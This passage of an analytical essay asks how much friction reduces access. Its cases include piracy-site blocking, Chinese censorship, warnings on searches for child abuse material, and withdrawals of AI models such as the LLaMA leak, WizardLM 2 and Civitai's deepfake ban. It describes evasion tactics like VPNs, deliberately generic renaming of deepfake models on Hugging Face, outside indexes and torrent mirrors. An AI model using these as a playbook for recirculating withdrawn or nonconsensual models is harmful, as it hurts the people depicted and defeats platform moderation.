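The news studies are a better guide to her behavior than the film experiment. Readers in Spain lost the small outlets and unfamiliar subjects that they would not have looked for. Similarly, if the article used to appear among the first ten results for the applicant's name, delisting it probably removes most visits from people like her. *r* could plausibly be 5% or 10%, though nobody has measured it.

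A former colleague who half remembers the case is different. He knows what he is looking for, and no other search result is a substitute for it. The film results probably overstate how easily he would give up, since he can't buy a lawful copy of the same information for $10. He is more like the customers who kept looking for their Canadian pharmacies, except that they could still find a link by searching for the pharmacy's name. He has to think of another search term, but that may take little effort, so his *r* could be well above a half.

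A study of server logs would count these two kinds of reader together. A 45% fall in visits might mean that nearly every stranger had stopped finding the page, while everyone who already knew the story still could. That would be a good result for most requesters, and better than the 45% figure suggests.

AI summaries make it harder to measure use by counting visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 people over a month. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to Google result pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary 1% of the time. Google tends to show summaries for certain kinds of question, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Still, people increasingly read about a page's contents without opening the page. If a summary drew on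 a delisted article, the publisher would record fewer visits even though people were still getting the information.

Chatbots that search the web could also become another route, and raise *r*. So far they seem to add to conventional search more than they replace it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that when more people gained access to ChatGPT's search function, use of ChatGPT rose but conventional search did not detectably fall overall. Households that had searched little before did cut back on conventional search, so a delisting by Google may already cover a smaller share of the ways they look people up.

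## Does friction stop people who are determined?

People keep looking for something as long as it is worth the effort to them. Friction increases that effort, so the people who want the material least give up first. This applies both to the employer who has never heard of a delisted story and to the former colleague who half remembers it.

Suppose the material is worth an effort of *v* to a person, reaching it used to take *c*, and friction adds *k*. The person would have looked for it before if *v* > *c*, and does so now only if *v* > *c* + *k*. If an article used to take one minute to find and now takes eleven, someone willing to spend five minutes gives up, but someone willing to spend an hour keeps looking.

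People's motivation to get past friction depends on how much better the material is than the next best alternative. Someone who loves a film may still have little reason to hunt for a pirated copy if a legal one costs a few dollars. Friction is also easier to overcome for people with technical skill, and they often have to make the effort only once. Somebody who has learned to use a VPN to get round one block can get round the next with almost no extra work.

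### How use can fall by 73% and harm by 17%

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for something harmful. Of these, 900 are casual and 100 are determined, and friction stops 80% of the casual seekers but only 10% of the determined ones.

| | Before | Stopped | Still reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Determined | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 730 | 270 |

The number of users falls by 73%. But suppose the determined people cause 90% of the harm, which means that each of them does 81 times as much harm as a casual seeker. Harm then falls by

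0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 9% + 8% = 17%.

Stopping every casual seeker would raise the reduction in harm only to 19%. To halve the harm, friction would have to stop 47% of the determined people as well as 80% of the casual ones. If all seekers did equal harm, harm would fall by the full 73%. An old debt notice is closer to this equal-harm case, while a dangerous AI model may be closer to the case where determined people do most of the harm.

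The example also assumes that nobody moves between the two groups, although some determined people presumably started out as casual seekers. If one casual seeker in twenty became determined each year, 45 would do so without friction and 9 with it, assuming that those who gave up stayed away. The difference of 36 people is more than three times the ten determined people whom friction stops directly. The 17% figure could therefore understate the benefit over several years if interest grows with exposure.

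These numbers are invented. Research on film piracy, Chinese censorship and searches for child abuse images gives some idea of what happens in practice, though few of the studies separate casual seekers from determined ones.

### Blocking pirate websites

Since 2011, British courts have ordered internet providers to block websites that help people pirate films. The websites stay online and anyone with a VPN can still reach them, so the blocks add friction without deleting anything. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) used browsing records to study three rounds of these orders. Nearly everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people by how often they had visited the sites beforehand. A block inconveniences only people who use the sites, and frequent visitors the most. If frequent visitors change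 their habits more than other people after a block, and had not already begun to, the block is probably the reason.

In 2012, internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site in the country. Visits to it fell by 80% to 95%, but its users went to other pirate sites and to VPN services, and the block produced no lasting rise in their legal viewing. This is an example of displacement, in which people who lose one route to material find another route to the same material or an equivalent.

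The results were different when providers blocked 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. People who had used the blocked sites increased their visits to legal subscription services by about 8% after the 2013 blocks and by 7% to 12% after the 2014 blocks. After the 2014 blocks, they also visited pirate sites that were still open less often.

Blocking many sites at once might have made people more afraid of the law, or it might have made piracy too much trouble. The 2013 data fit the second explanation better. Some of the blocked sites were link sites, which direct users to films stored on file-hosting services called cyberlockers. Visits to cyberlockers fell even though providers had not blocked them. If people had been afraid, visits to the remaining torrent sites, which help users copy files from one another, should also have fallen, but they did not. Danaher and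 colleagues conclude that people left because finding another site and learning to use it took too much effort. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because frequent visitors were already turning to other torrent sites before the blocks began.

Heavy use of something is a poor guide to how hard people will work to keep it, at least when there is a close substitute. In the 2013 data, the heaviest users' visits to the blocked sites fell from 51.5 a month to 5. Their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 6.1 to 6.8, their visits to cyberlockers fell from 8.8 to 2.6, and their visits to legal streaming services rose from 3.9 to 6.8. These are raw averages, and the count may have missed new pirate sites. Still, people who had been visiting pirate sites more than once a day seem to have been keen on films and not especially attached to piracy.

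The gain for legal services was also small in absolute terms. The 2014 blocks led to about one extra viewing session per affected person every four to six months.

### Do the results hold elsewhere?

The same researchers have done similar studies in India and Brazil. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a 2024 working paper on three large rounds of blocking, all of which increased legal viewing. In *From Bootleg to Binge*, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) studied an earlier Brazilian case, in which police raided and shut down one very popular site, MegafilmesHD. The table compares these results with the British ones.

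| Action | Sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to legal services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2012 | 1 blocked | Rose | No lasting change |
| Britain, 2013 | 19 blocked | Fell for cyberlockers only | +8% |
| Britain, 2014 | 53 blocked | Fell | +7% to +12% |
| Brazil, 2015 | 1 shut down | +20% for similar sites | +6% (Netflix) |
| India, 2019 | 380 blocked | No significant rise | +8.1% |
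| India, 2020 | 173 blocked | No significant rise | +3.1% |
| Brazil, 2021 | 174 blocked | Rose | +5.2% |

Closing a single pirate site had some effect in the exceptional case of MegafilmesHD. The site was unusually convenient, with a Portuguese interface and Portuguese subtitles or dubbing, and had about 60 million visits a month. Some of its users moved to Netflix, but many moved to similar pirate sites. Men, city dwellers and people in the professional class were more likely to choose another pirate site. Students and unemployed people were the least likely to take up Netflix, probably because they could not afford it.

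In India, the second round of blocks had a smaller effect than the first, possibly because repeated blocking brings diminishing returns. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), an earlier version of the British study, suggested that this might happen because the remaining pirates may be more scattered or less willing to pay. The persistence rule also predicts diminishing returns. In the example above, determined people are a tenth of seekers before the friction and a third of those who are left. But the second Indian round also covered fewer than half as many sites, which alone could explain the difference.

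This research has the same film-industry backing as the film experiment, so evidence from another team is useful. In *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks*, Reis, Matos and Ferreira (2024) worked with a large telecommunications company whose country had begun blocking pirate sites in batches, without going to court. Internet traffic fell significantly, which suggests less piracy. Households watched slightly more television but otherwise did not significantly change their use of the legal services in their subscription packages.

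People therefore seem able to give up piracy without an attractive replacement, although the users in this study may have had one. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, uploads fell more than downloads, so some users may have switched from BitTorrent, which involves uploading, to pirate streaming or to legal services that the researchers did not measure.

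Some users also learned to get past the blocks. Searches for "VPN", "proxy" and "DNS" (the system that the blocks relied on) rose sharply when the blocks began, then returned to normal after a few months. In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of DNS Blocks on Digital Piracy Activity*, Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2017) found that districts with more of these searches also had more people still using BitTorrent afterwards. The blocks worked less well in households with teenagers, perhaps because teenagers had more time and skill to get around them.

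It is unclear how long the effects last. The British study followed people for only three months after each round. Brett Danaher told TorrentFreak that a study of the German site Kino.to had found only short-lived effects, and an Italian study of more than two dozen sites later found something similar. But Reis and colleagues saw no noticeable rebound in traffic. Blocking can also harm people who have nothing to do with piracy. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, warns of a substantial risk of unintended side effects from national blocking laws in the EU.

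### Censorship in China

China's government blocks many foreign websites, but people with a VPN can often reach them. In her book *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts compares this sort of censorship to a tax on information. The state doesn't have to make foreign news impossible to read if a little inconvenience deters most people.

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of removing friction. Between 2015 and 2017, they ran an experiment with university students in Beijing, giving some of them free access to the uncensored internet and tracking what they read and believed over 18 months. The experiment included about 1,400 students, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI.

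Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. But when the researchers also encouraged them to read it for a limited time, students read more of it and continued after the encouragement stopped. An article by the American Economic Association reports that these students became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan on leaving China. Yang concluded that people need to know where to look as well as have access.

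For most of these students, *v* was already low, so making access easier made little difference. But their lack of interest was not permanent, and it may have come partly from living behind the firewall and not knowing what it blocked. A barrier like this can look stronger than it is, because it holds as long as few people care about what it hides. Publicity or encouragement can make more people care, even if the barrier itself stays the same.

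The opposite case is a barrier that suddenly cuts people off from something they already use. China blocked Instagram on 28 September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) used data on millions of individual online actions to study how Instagram's users responded. According to an account published by the Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, about half of the users in mainland China stopped using Instagram, and the other half used a VPN to get around the block.

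The VPNs also gave these users access to Facebook, Twitter and politically sensitive Wikipedia pages that China had long blocked. Downloads and use of such sites rose on the day of the block. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that by 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs. At one point, users of a single discussion forum were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute.

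This happened because people only have to learn to use a VPN once. Suppose learning takes 10 units of effort, and a user would spend 12 units to reach Instagram but only 2 to reach the blocked Wikipedia pages. While Instagram is open, she has no reason to get a VPN, because the pages alone aren't worth the effort. Once the government blocks Instagram, a VPN is worth having, and she can then read the pages with almost no extra effort. Blocking one popular service therefore removed the friction from many less popular ones.

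This is consistent with Chen and Yang's experiment, in which students received access but mostly ignored the news. The Instagram users had their own reason to learn the tool and use it often, and some of them then explored other blocked sites. Among millions of users, even a small share doing this can produce a large rise in visits to those sites.

The Instagram block made about half of the mainland users give up a service they had been using freely, which is a large effect for an obstacle that a free app could get round. The drawback for the censors was that the other half now had a way past the rest of the firewall.

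### Searches for child abuse images

Images of child sexual abuse are a harder test, because no legal version of the material exists and some of the people who look for it are strongly motivated. In November 2013, Google and Microsoft announced that they were removing such material from their search indexes, filtering results and showing warnings on certain searches. *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) tracked how often people used 72 English-language queries closely associated with the material, and found that such searches fell 67% over a year. There was no comparable fall on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had taken no similar steps.

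The comparison suggests that Google and Microsoft's measures caused the decline, rather than a general loss of interest. It is imperfect because many Yandex users lived in places where possessing the material was not a crime. Steel also could not see what individual searchers viewed, and some may have switched to words that were not on his list. The main problem is that the companies made several changes at once, amid international publicity. The 67% figure therefore combines the effect of the removals and filters, which were friction, with that of the warnings, which may have worked by making people afraid that somebody was watching.

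A newer study, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), looks at the warnings alone. Google shows a box at the top of the results when its software classifies a search as seeking this material. In February 2025 it changed the message in several countries. The old message mostly told people how to report illegal images, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for them and offered confidential help. The study compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new message with about 372,000 in five countries where Google showed no box. The new message reduced the rate of repeat searches for this material within a session by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0).

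This is the effect of replacing one warning with another, so it is weak evidence of how much a warning achieves compared with none. It suggests that wording matters. The researchers had only three weeks of data from before the change, and a news story about an arrest in Denmark temporarily disrupted the comparison. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to a help service, though some people may have telephoned instead.

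Pornhub, a large pornography site, already blocked searches for sexual images of children. In an 18-month trial in Britain, it also showed people who tried these searches a warning and a chatbot that directed them to a helpline. Pornhub reported that 82% of the people who triggered the warning did not appear to search for the material again, according to *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024), published by IWF, the British charity that helped develop the chatbot. Umbach and colleagues specify that this means within the same session. Most of these people went on to watch legal videos or make other searches.

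The warning does not account for all of the 82%, because some people would have searched only once anyway, and there was little point in repeating a search that returned nothing. The fall in the number of such searches on the site during the trial is better evidence that the warning worked. Few people sought help. The chatbot led to 490 visits to the helpline's website and about 68 calls and chats.

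How well these measures work depends partly on how people first come across the material. Steel thought there was little evidence that anyone found it by accident. Umbach and colleagues cite later surveys in which most people who admitted viewing it said they had first come across it accidentally on the open web. People have an obvious motive to claim this even if it is false, but if many of them are telling the truth, a search engine can reach them before they become determined. Umbach and colleagues accept that their warning misses experienced users who go straight to hidden networks, and think it is mainly useful for stopping people early. Those people are like the 36 in the earlier example whom friction prevents from becoming determined.

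### When people go somewhere else

Searches can fall on one service without people viewing less of the material. Suppose 100 people search for it on one search engine, and 67 stop searching there after the engine's owner takes action. If 27 of those 67 move to another engine, the first engine loses 67% of these users, but the total number of people searching falls by only 40%. The 27 who moved are probably more determined than the 40 who gave up, so harm may fall by less than 40%.

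Steel found Americans using Yandex, where they had little reason to fear being reported to US police. His figures don't measure how many had moved there because of the changes at Google and Microsoft. Google's logs can't measure this either because, as Umbach and colleagues point out, a person who stops searching after the warning looks the same in the data as one who closes Google and opens Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity and can reach hidden websites. They also followed people for only one session, so someone who came back the next day would count as deterred.

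Companies and regulators can easily mistake a fall in traffic to blocked services for a fall in piracy. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, has cited reduced traffic to blocked services as proof that its Piracy Shield blocking system works. But according to TorrentFreak's *‘Piracy Shield’ Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest*, users may have moved to pirate services that aren't blocked yet, and less piracy would not necessarily mean more paying customers.

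The studies of pirate sites in Britain and Brazil measure displacement better, because they followed the same people across many websites and could count at least some of those who moved. Researchers can hardly recruit a similar panel of people who look for child abuse images, so the evidence is likely to stay weak for the material where displacement matters most.

### When does friction work?

Friction works better when few usable routes remain, but counting websites is a crude way to judge this because some routes depend on others. Danaher, Hersh and Smith contrast the closure of Megaupload, a cyberlocker that stored pirated films, with that of Kino.to, which only linked to films stored elsewhere. Closing Megaupload raised digital film sales by 6.5% to 8.5%, while closing Kino.to moved people to other pirate sites without raising legal viewing. Megaupload's closure broke the links on many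 other sites, and replacing it meant uploading a huge collection of files again, whereas replacing Kino.to only took a new list of links.

Friction also works better when there is a close substitute that is easier than getting round the obstacle. This is probably the main reason even heavy users of pirate sites in Britain switched. Without a substitute, friction works only if people don't want the material very much. That was true of most of the Beijing students, and apparently of many people who saw a warning on Pornhub, but is unlikely to be true of the people who do the most harm.

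The evidence for introducing friction gradually is weaker. It comes mainly from the Instagram block. The British results seem to suggest the opposite, since blocking 19 sites at once worked better than blocking one. If providers had blocked the 19 sites one by one, users could have moved each time to another site they already knew.

These findings are compatible if people's responses depend on what they lost. British pirates lost several familiar ways to watch films but could still watch many of the same films legally. Instagram's users could get back the service, and the people they followed there, only by using a VPN. Closing several routes together therefore makes sense when people have an acceptable alternative. When they don't, it is safer to add friction before many of them depend on the material, because a sudden block later gives them a reason to learn how to get round it.

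## What has happened when AI models were withdrawn from hosting platforms?

Developers and hosting platforms have withdrawn AI models from public view several times since 2023, but copies of the best-known ones are still online. A withdrawal may still take some copies out of circulation, depending on how far the files have already spread.

### How model files spread

Developers publish a model by uploading its weights to a repository, a folder of files on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads the files can upload them again from another account.

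Many re-uploads are altered versions. Some users compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. A model with 141 billion parameters (the learned numbers) takes up about 282 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only about 70 gigabytes at half a byte. Other users fine-tune a model by training it further, or publish an adapter, a small file that changes a larger model's output. Platforms can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, but any change to the file changes the hash.

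The fullest figures on language models come from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models whose safety training had been removed. It found 3,471 such original models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The figures are approximate because a single language model sorted the repositories and no human checked its work.

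Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of uploads. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used such models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program that can install a model with one command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and several months before the supply of models jumped.

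Image models spread between platforms too. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 image models, counting versions and copies separately, whose uploaders advertised them for uses that platforms prohibit or restrict. About three quarters were for sexual images. About 41% were copies that one platform had taken from another, and about 9% had descriptions with links to the same model elsewhere, so users who had read them knew where else to find it if one page disappeared. Two companies also ran 3,930 of the models on their own computers, so customers didn't need to download them.

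Some uploaders object to this copying. Four developers in the study had filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases. The phrases helped them find unauthorised copies through a web search, and could also prompt a strictly moderated platform to remove a copy. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the phrases led to a removal.

Peer-to-peer sharing is the hardest route to close. In a network such as BitTorrent, people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so every downloader can become a source. Someone who keeps the complete file available is called a seeder. There is no central store that a platform could empty, and the file remains available as long as somebody is seeding it. If there are *n* seeders and each is online a share *p* of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is online is

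1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each seeder is online half the time, independently of the others, seven seeders make the file available 99% of the time. A few volunteers can therefore keep a model available, although downloading it may be slow.

### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later a user of the forum 4chan posted a torrent for the model, a small file that BitTorrent uses to find a download. Other people soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that someone proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page to "save bandwidth".

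Meta sent at least two takedown requests, and possibly many more. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, published the week after the leak, describes one that had already taken a user's GitHub repository offline. Another, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), is public. In that notice, dated 20 March, Meta named one repository but alleged that all or most of its forks (copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original) also infringed its copyright. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

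GitHub seldom hosts model weights, so most of the 403 repositories it removed probably helped people download LLaMA rather than containing the model itself. Removing them would then have been closer to delisting than to deletion. It may have deterred people who didn't know how to use a torrent, but GitHub could not remove the torrent itself. Nobody seems to have published figures for how many people downloaded LLaMA before or after the takedown notices.

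In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta to complain about its vetting of applicants. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, summarises their letter, which said the full model had appeared online within days. The application form had added friction, but it lost most of its effect once one person shared their copy. By the time of the GitHub notice, the torrent had been circulating for more than two weeks.

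### WizardLM 2, April 2024

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM 2, a family of language models that its researchers announced on 15 April 2024. It deleted the models within hours. By then several people had downloaded them and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media.

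The researchers said they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. According to a report by The Information, excerpted on Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve models before publication and tests whether they can, for example, create violent content. Commercial hosts had also been quick to offer the model. OctoAI had only just made the largest version available to its customers when Microsoft withdrew it, according to the company's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

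The model remained in use for years. Another commercial host, Novita AI, still offered it in October 2025 (*microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*). In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, the Hugging Face page for one re-upload, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. This doesn't mean 9,808 users, because the same person or program can download a model many times. The number is also small compared with the millions of downloads that popular open models get, and by then most people who wanted a capable language model could choose newer ones.

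Microsoft may not have had much power to demand that the copies be removed, because the re-uploaded model's description gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone redistribute the files. If Microsoft did ask Hugging Face to remove the copies, this one stayed up anyway, but if it never asked, the case is poor evidence about how well takedown requests work. The case does show how little time there is to withdraw a model, since strangers copied this one within a few hours and it was still being downloaded two years later.

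### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a platform for sharing image-generation models, and many of its users wanted to make pictures of particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making such deepfakes, most of them on Civitai, and almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 were adapters tailored to a real person.

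In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors. The ban was expected to hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography "at least temporarily", according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models.

Unlike Microsoft, Civitai gave its users warning. It had tightened its content rules in April, and when it announced the ban, it gave the original uploaders a short time before removing their models. Earlier in May, some users had begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord. They downloaded models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using software that handled files in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July, Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the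 deleted models.

The archivists gave the copies generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face did not find them. They also built a separate website that matched the deleted models to their new locations, and users went there to find the files. The arrangement resembles a delisting in reverse, because the files were hard to find on the platform that stored them but easy to find through an outside index. The generic names made the copies harder for moderators to notice and barely hindered people who knew about the index.

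Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but the models were still up more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokeswoman invited people to report any content that broke the guidelines. Transformer sent the company a list of the models' addresses. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of those models and had not banned the most prolific uploaders.

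The archive was still large a year later. In Wang and colleagues' data, updated to 31 May 2026, the archive site linked to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face. In total, 424 accounts had uploaded them to 942 repositories, about 80% of which had no description or an empty one. The site listed 8,318 of the models in the study, and 997 of them were no longer available on Civitai, where they had come from. Most of the files on Hugging Face did not involve real people, since the study found only 935 models that did across all eight platforms.

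Wang and colleagues also describe a mass migration to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. "Migration" may be misleading, because the archive copies listings from other platforms and its sudden growth could have been one bulk import. The uploaders did not leave Civitai, where new uploads of the models in the study went from 451 in April to 446 in May.

Nobody has published download figures that would show whether people used the banned models less, but the number of copies is some indication. If Civitai deleted 50,000 models and about 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, then roughly nine tenths did not, or at least the reporter did not find them. Wagner and Cetinic point out that people who had already downloaded the missing models could keep using them. New users may have had no public source for many of them, which would be a substantial partial recall.

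But the archivists probably saved the most popular models first. If the surviving tenth of the models had accounted for half of all downloads and remained as easy to find, downloads would have fallen by only half. The fall would be larger if some users never learned about the separate index, and smaller if people who couldn't find one model settled for another.

People who used the banned models may no longer need a model of a particular person, because general image-editing tools can start from an ordinary photograph. AI Forensics' audit *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026) tested nine prominent tools that people could use on Hugging Face without downloading them. Seven produced a sexualised version of the AI-generated test picture. Even if the ban had removed every copy of every banned model, some of their users would have had an equivalent on the same platform that hosted the archive.

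### Takedowns after the Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines of code, and that people had copied it across GitHub within hours. The leak did not include any model weights, but the takedowns that followed are a useful comparison because they show how a platform can remove thousands of repositories quickly and what can go wrong when it does.

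GitHub initially reported that it was processing takedown notices against a network of about 8,100 repositories. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic then withdrew most of the request, leaving one repository and 96 forks. That was about 1.2% of the repositories originally targeted. The original request had included legitimate forks, and Anthropic called this an accident, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026).

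heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes more than 8,100 takedown requests, but that figure appears to be the number of repositories. As with LLaMA, a single notice can cover a whole network of forks. That makes removal much less laborious than a delisting request, which has to list every URL. It also means that one mistaken assumption about the forks can take down thousands of pages that have nothing to do with the leak.

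Programmers also rewrote the leaked program as a new project called Claw-Code, which a search for exact copies would miss. Nobody can read and rewrite model weights this way, but people can compress or fine-tune them, which takes less work than rewriting a large program and also produces versions that such a search would miss.

### The malicious repository, May 2026

In May 2026 somebody uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face. The uploader copied the real model's description almost word for word, but the repository contained a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. In under 18 hours the repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes and reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The security company HiddenLayer discovered it on 7 May and described the incident in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face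 Repository* (2026). Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

The reported downloads average more than 13,000 an hour. HiddenLayer thought the numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look trustworthy. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, but the company had no similar breakdown of the downloads. Nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how many downloads were real, but if 1% were, about 2,400 people or programs fetched the files before the removal, and if 10% were, about 24,000 did.

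Even the lower figure would be far more copies than it would take to keep a leaked model available. But the people who downloaded the fake were looking for a respectable model and found the fake near the top of a popular list. A platform that can't remove a file within hours could still keep it off that list.

The case also suggests a kind of friction that platforms don't have to add. HiddenLayer linked the attack to six other repositories, uploaded on 24 April, that posed as versions of popular models, including one advertised as uncensored. Anyone who wants a withdrawn model has to get it from a stranger, whose copy may contain malware. A similar worry seems to have put off customers of uncertified online pharmacies after Google's advertising ban. Publishing the original file's hash removes much of this risk because users can check that their copy is identical, but they can't use it to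 check a compressed or fine-tuned version.

### Volunteer mirrors

Some supporters of open AI models want to prevent companies from withdrawing them. LlamaTor, an early attempt to share models over BitTorrent, began in September 2023 and attracted little interest. The project's catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, lists 60 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and no code changes after January 2025.

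More projects appeared in 2026. Their supporters worried about censorship and about what might happen to Hugging Face under a new owner, according to *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, which mentions Hugging Bay and llama.garden. Pirate Face may be the most ambitious of the projects. It promises on its home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, that its torrents "can never be taken down".

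Pirate Face advertises more than 669,000 "eligible" models, but this counts the models it could mirror, whether or not they have a seeder. The live list on its home page shows between one and nine seeders for each model that has any. Other figures on the page, such as 1,240 seeders, seem to illustrate how the service would look. The table gives three examples from the live list, along with the much larger number shown next to each, which is apparently the model's download count on Hugging Face.

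| Model | Size | Seeders | Downloads shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 91 MB | 7 | 252 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7 | 7.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 1 | 497,000 |

People evidently still get these models from Hugging Face, which continues to host them. The torrents also draw on Hugging Face's servers, so their current speed doesn't show how well they would work without it. If the only source of the 765-gigabyte model were a single volunteer with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, one download would take about three and a half days. The mirror would have preserved the model, but many casual users would give up on downloading it.

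More volunteers might start seeding if Hugging Face removed a popular model. The Civitai archivists organised within weeks, and Instagram users in China learned to use VPNs in days. The low numbers are evidence that mirrors get little use now, when few people have a reason to use one, but we can't infer from them how many people would use one after a removal.

Pirate Face lists only models that are under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both permissive, and already on Hugging Face when submitted. A stolen model would therefore not qualify, but a withdrawn one might if its developer had released it under one of those licences and somebody had put a copy back on Hugging Face, as happened with WizardLM 2. People who don't care about licences could use the same software and practices, though the 4chan user who leaked LLaMA did not need a special mirror.

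### The withdrawals nobody hears about

Reporters wrote about LLaMA, WizardLM 2 and the Civitai ban because the copies were easy to find. When a platform removes a model and nobody re-uploads it, reporters usually don't cover it. The known cases therefore overstate how often withdrawals fail, possibly by a lot.

In a hypothetical set of 100 withdrawals, 80 succeed and 20 fail. If the press covers half of the failures and only one of the successes, readers hear of ten failures and one success. They would conclude that 91% of withdrawals fail, when the true figure is 20%. The actual failure rate could be much higher than in this example, but we can't determine it from the published cases.

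Official records of these withdrawals are incomplete. Hugging Face publishes a log of legal notices, *takedown-notices*, but it had been revised only 32 times between 2022 and mid-2024, and removals under the platform's own rules can happen without a legal notice. Some of those removals become public only by chance. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, for instance, revealed that the company had taken down several models that imitated China's president singing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

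The disappearance of one account may have made some language models harder to get. Three accounts made most of the compressed copies, and the second largest, with 936, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. It isn't clear whether the platform or the owner removed it. 10a Labs writes that copies of the files persist elsewhere but doesn't give a count, and some of the 936 may have been the only convenient version of a particular model.

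Surveys of archives, like news reports, are biased toward models that survived. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that had survived removal from Civitai, but a removed model that nobody had archived could not appear in their sample, so the 997 can't be turned into a survival rate. There is a rough survival rate for the models of real people, about one in ten on Hugging Face, only because Wagner and Cetinic had recorded what was on Civitai before the ban and gave the reporter a list of the deleted models.

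Download counts would be better still, but a public count normally disappears along with the page it describes. An archive's counts can also be misleading. The models on the archive site that Wang and colleagues studied averaged about 23,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 for those on Civitai. But the site mostly lists files that other platforms store and may have carried over their download counts, so the difference doesn't show that removal made the models more popular.

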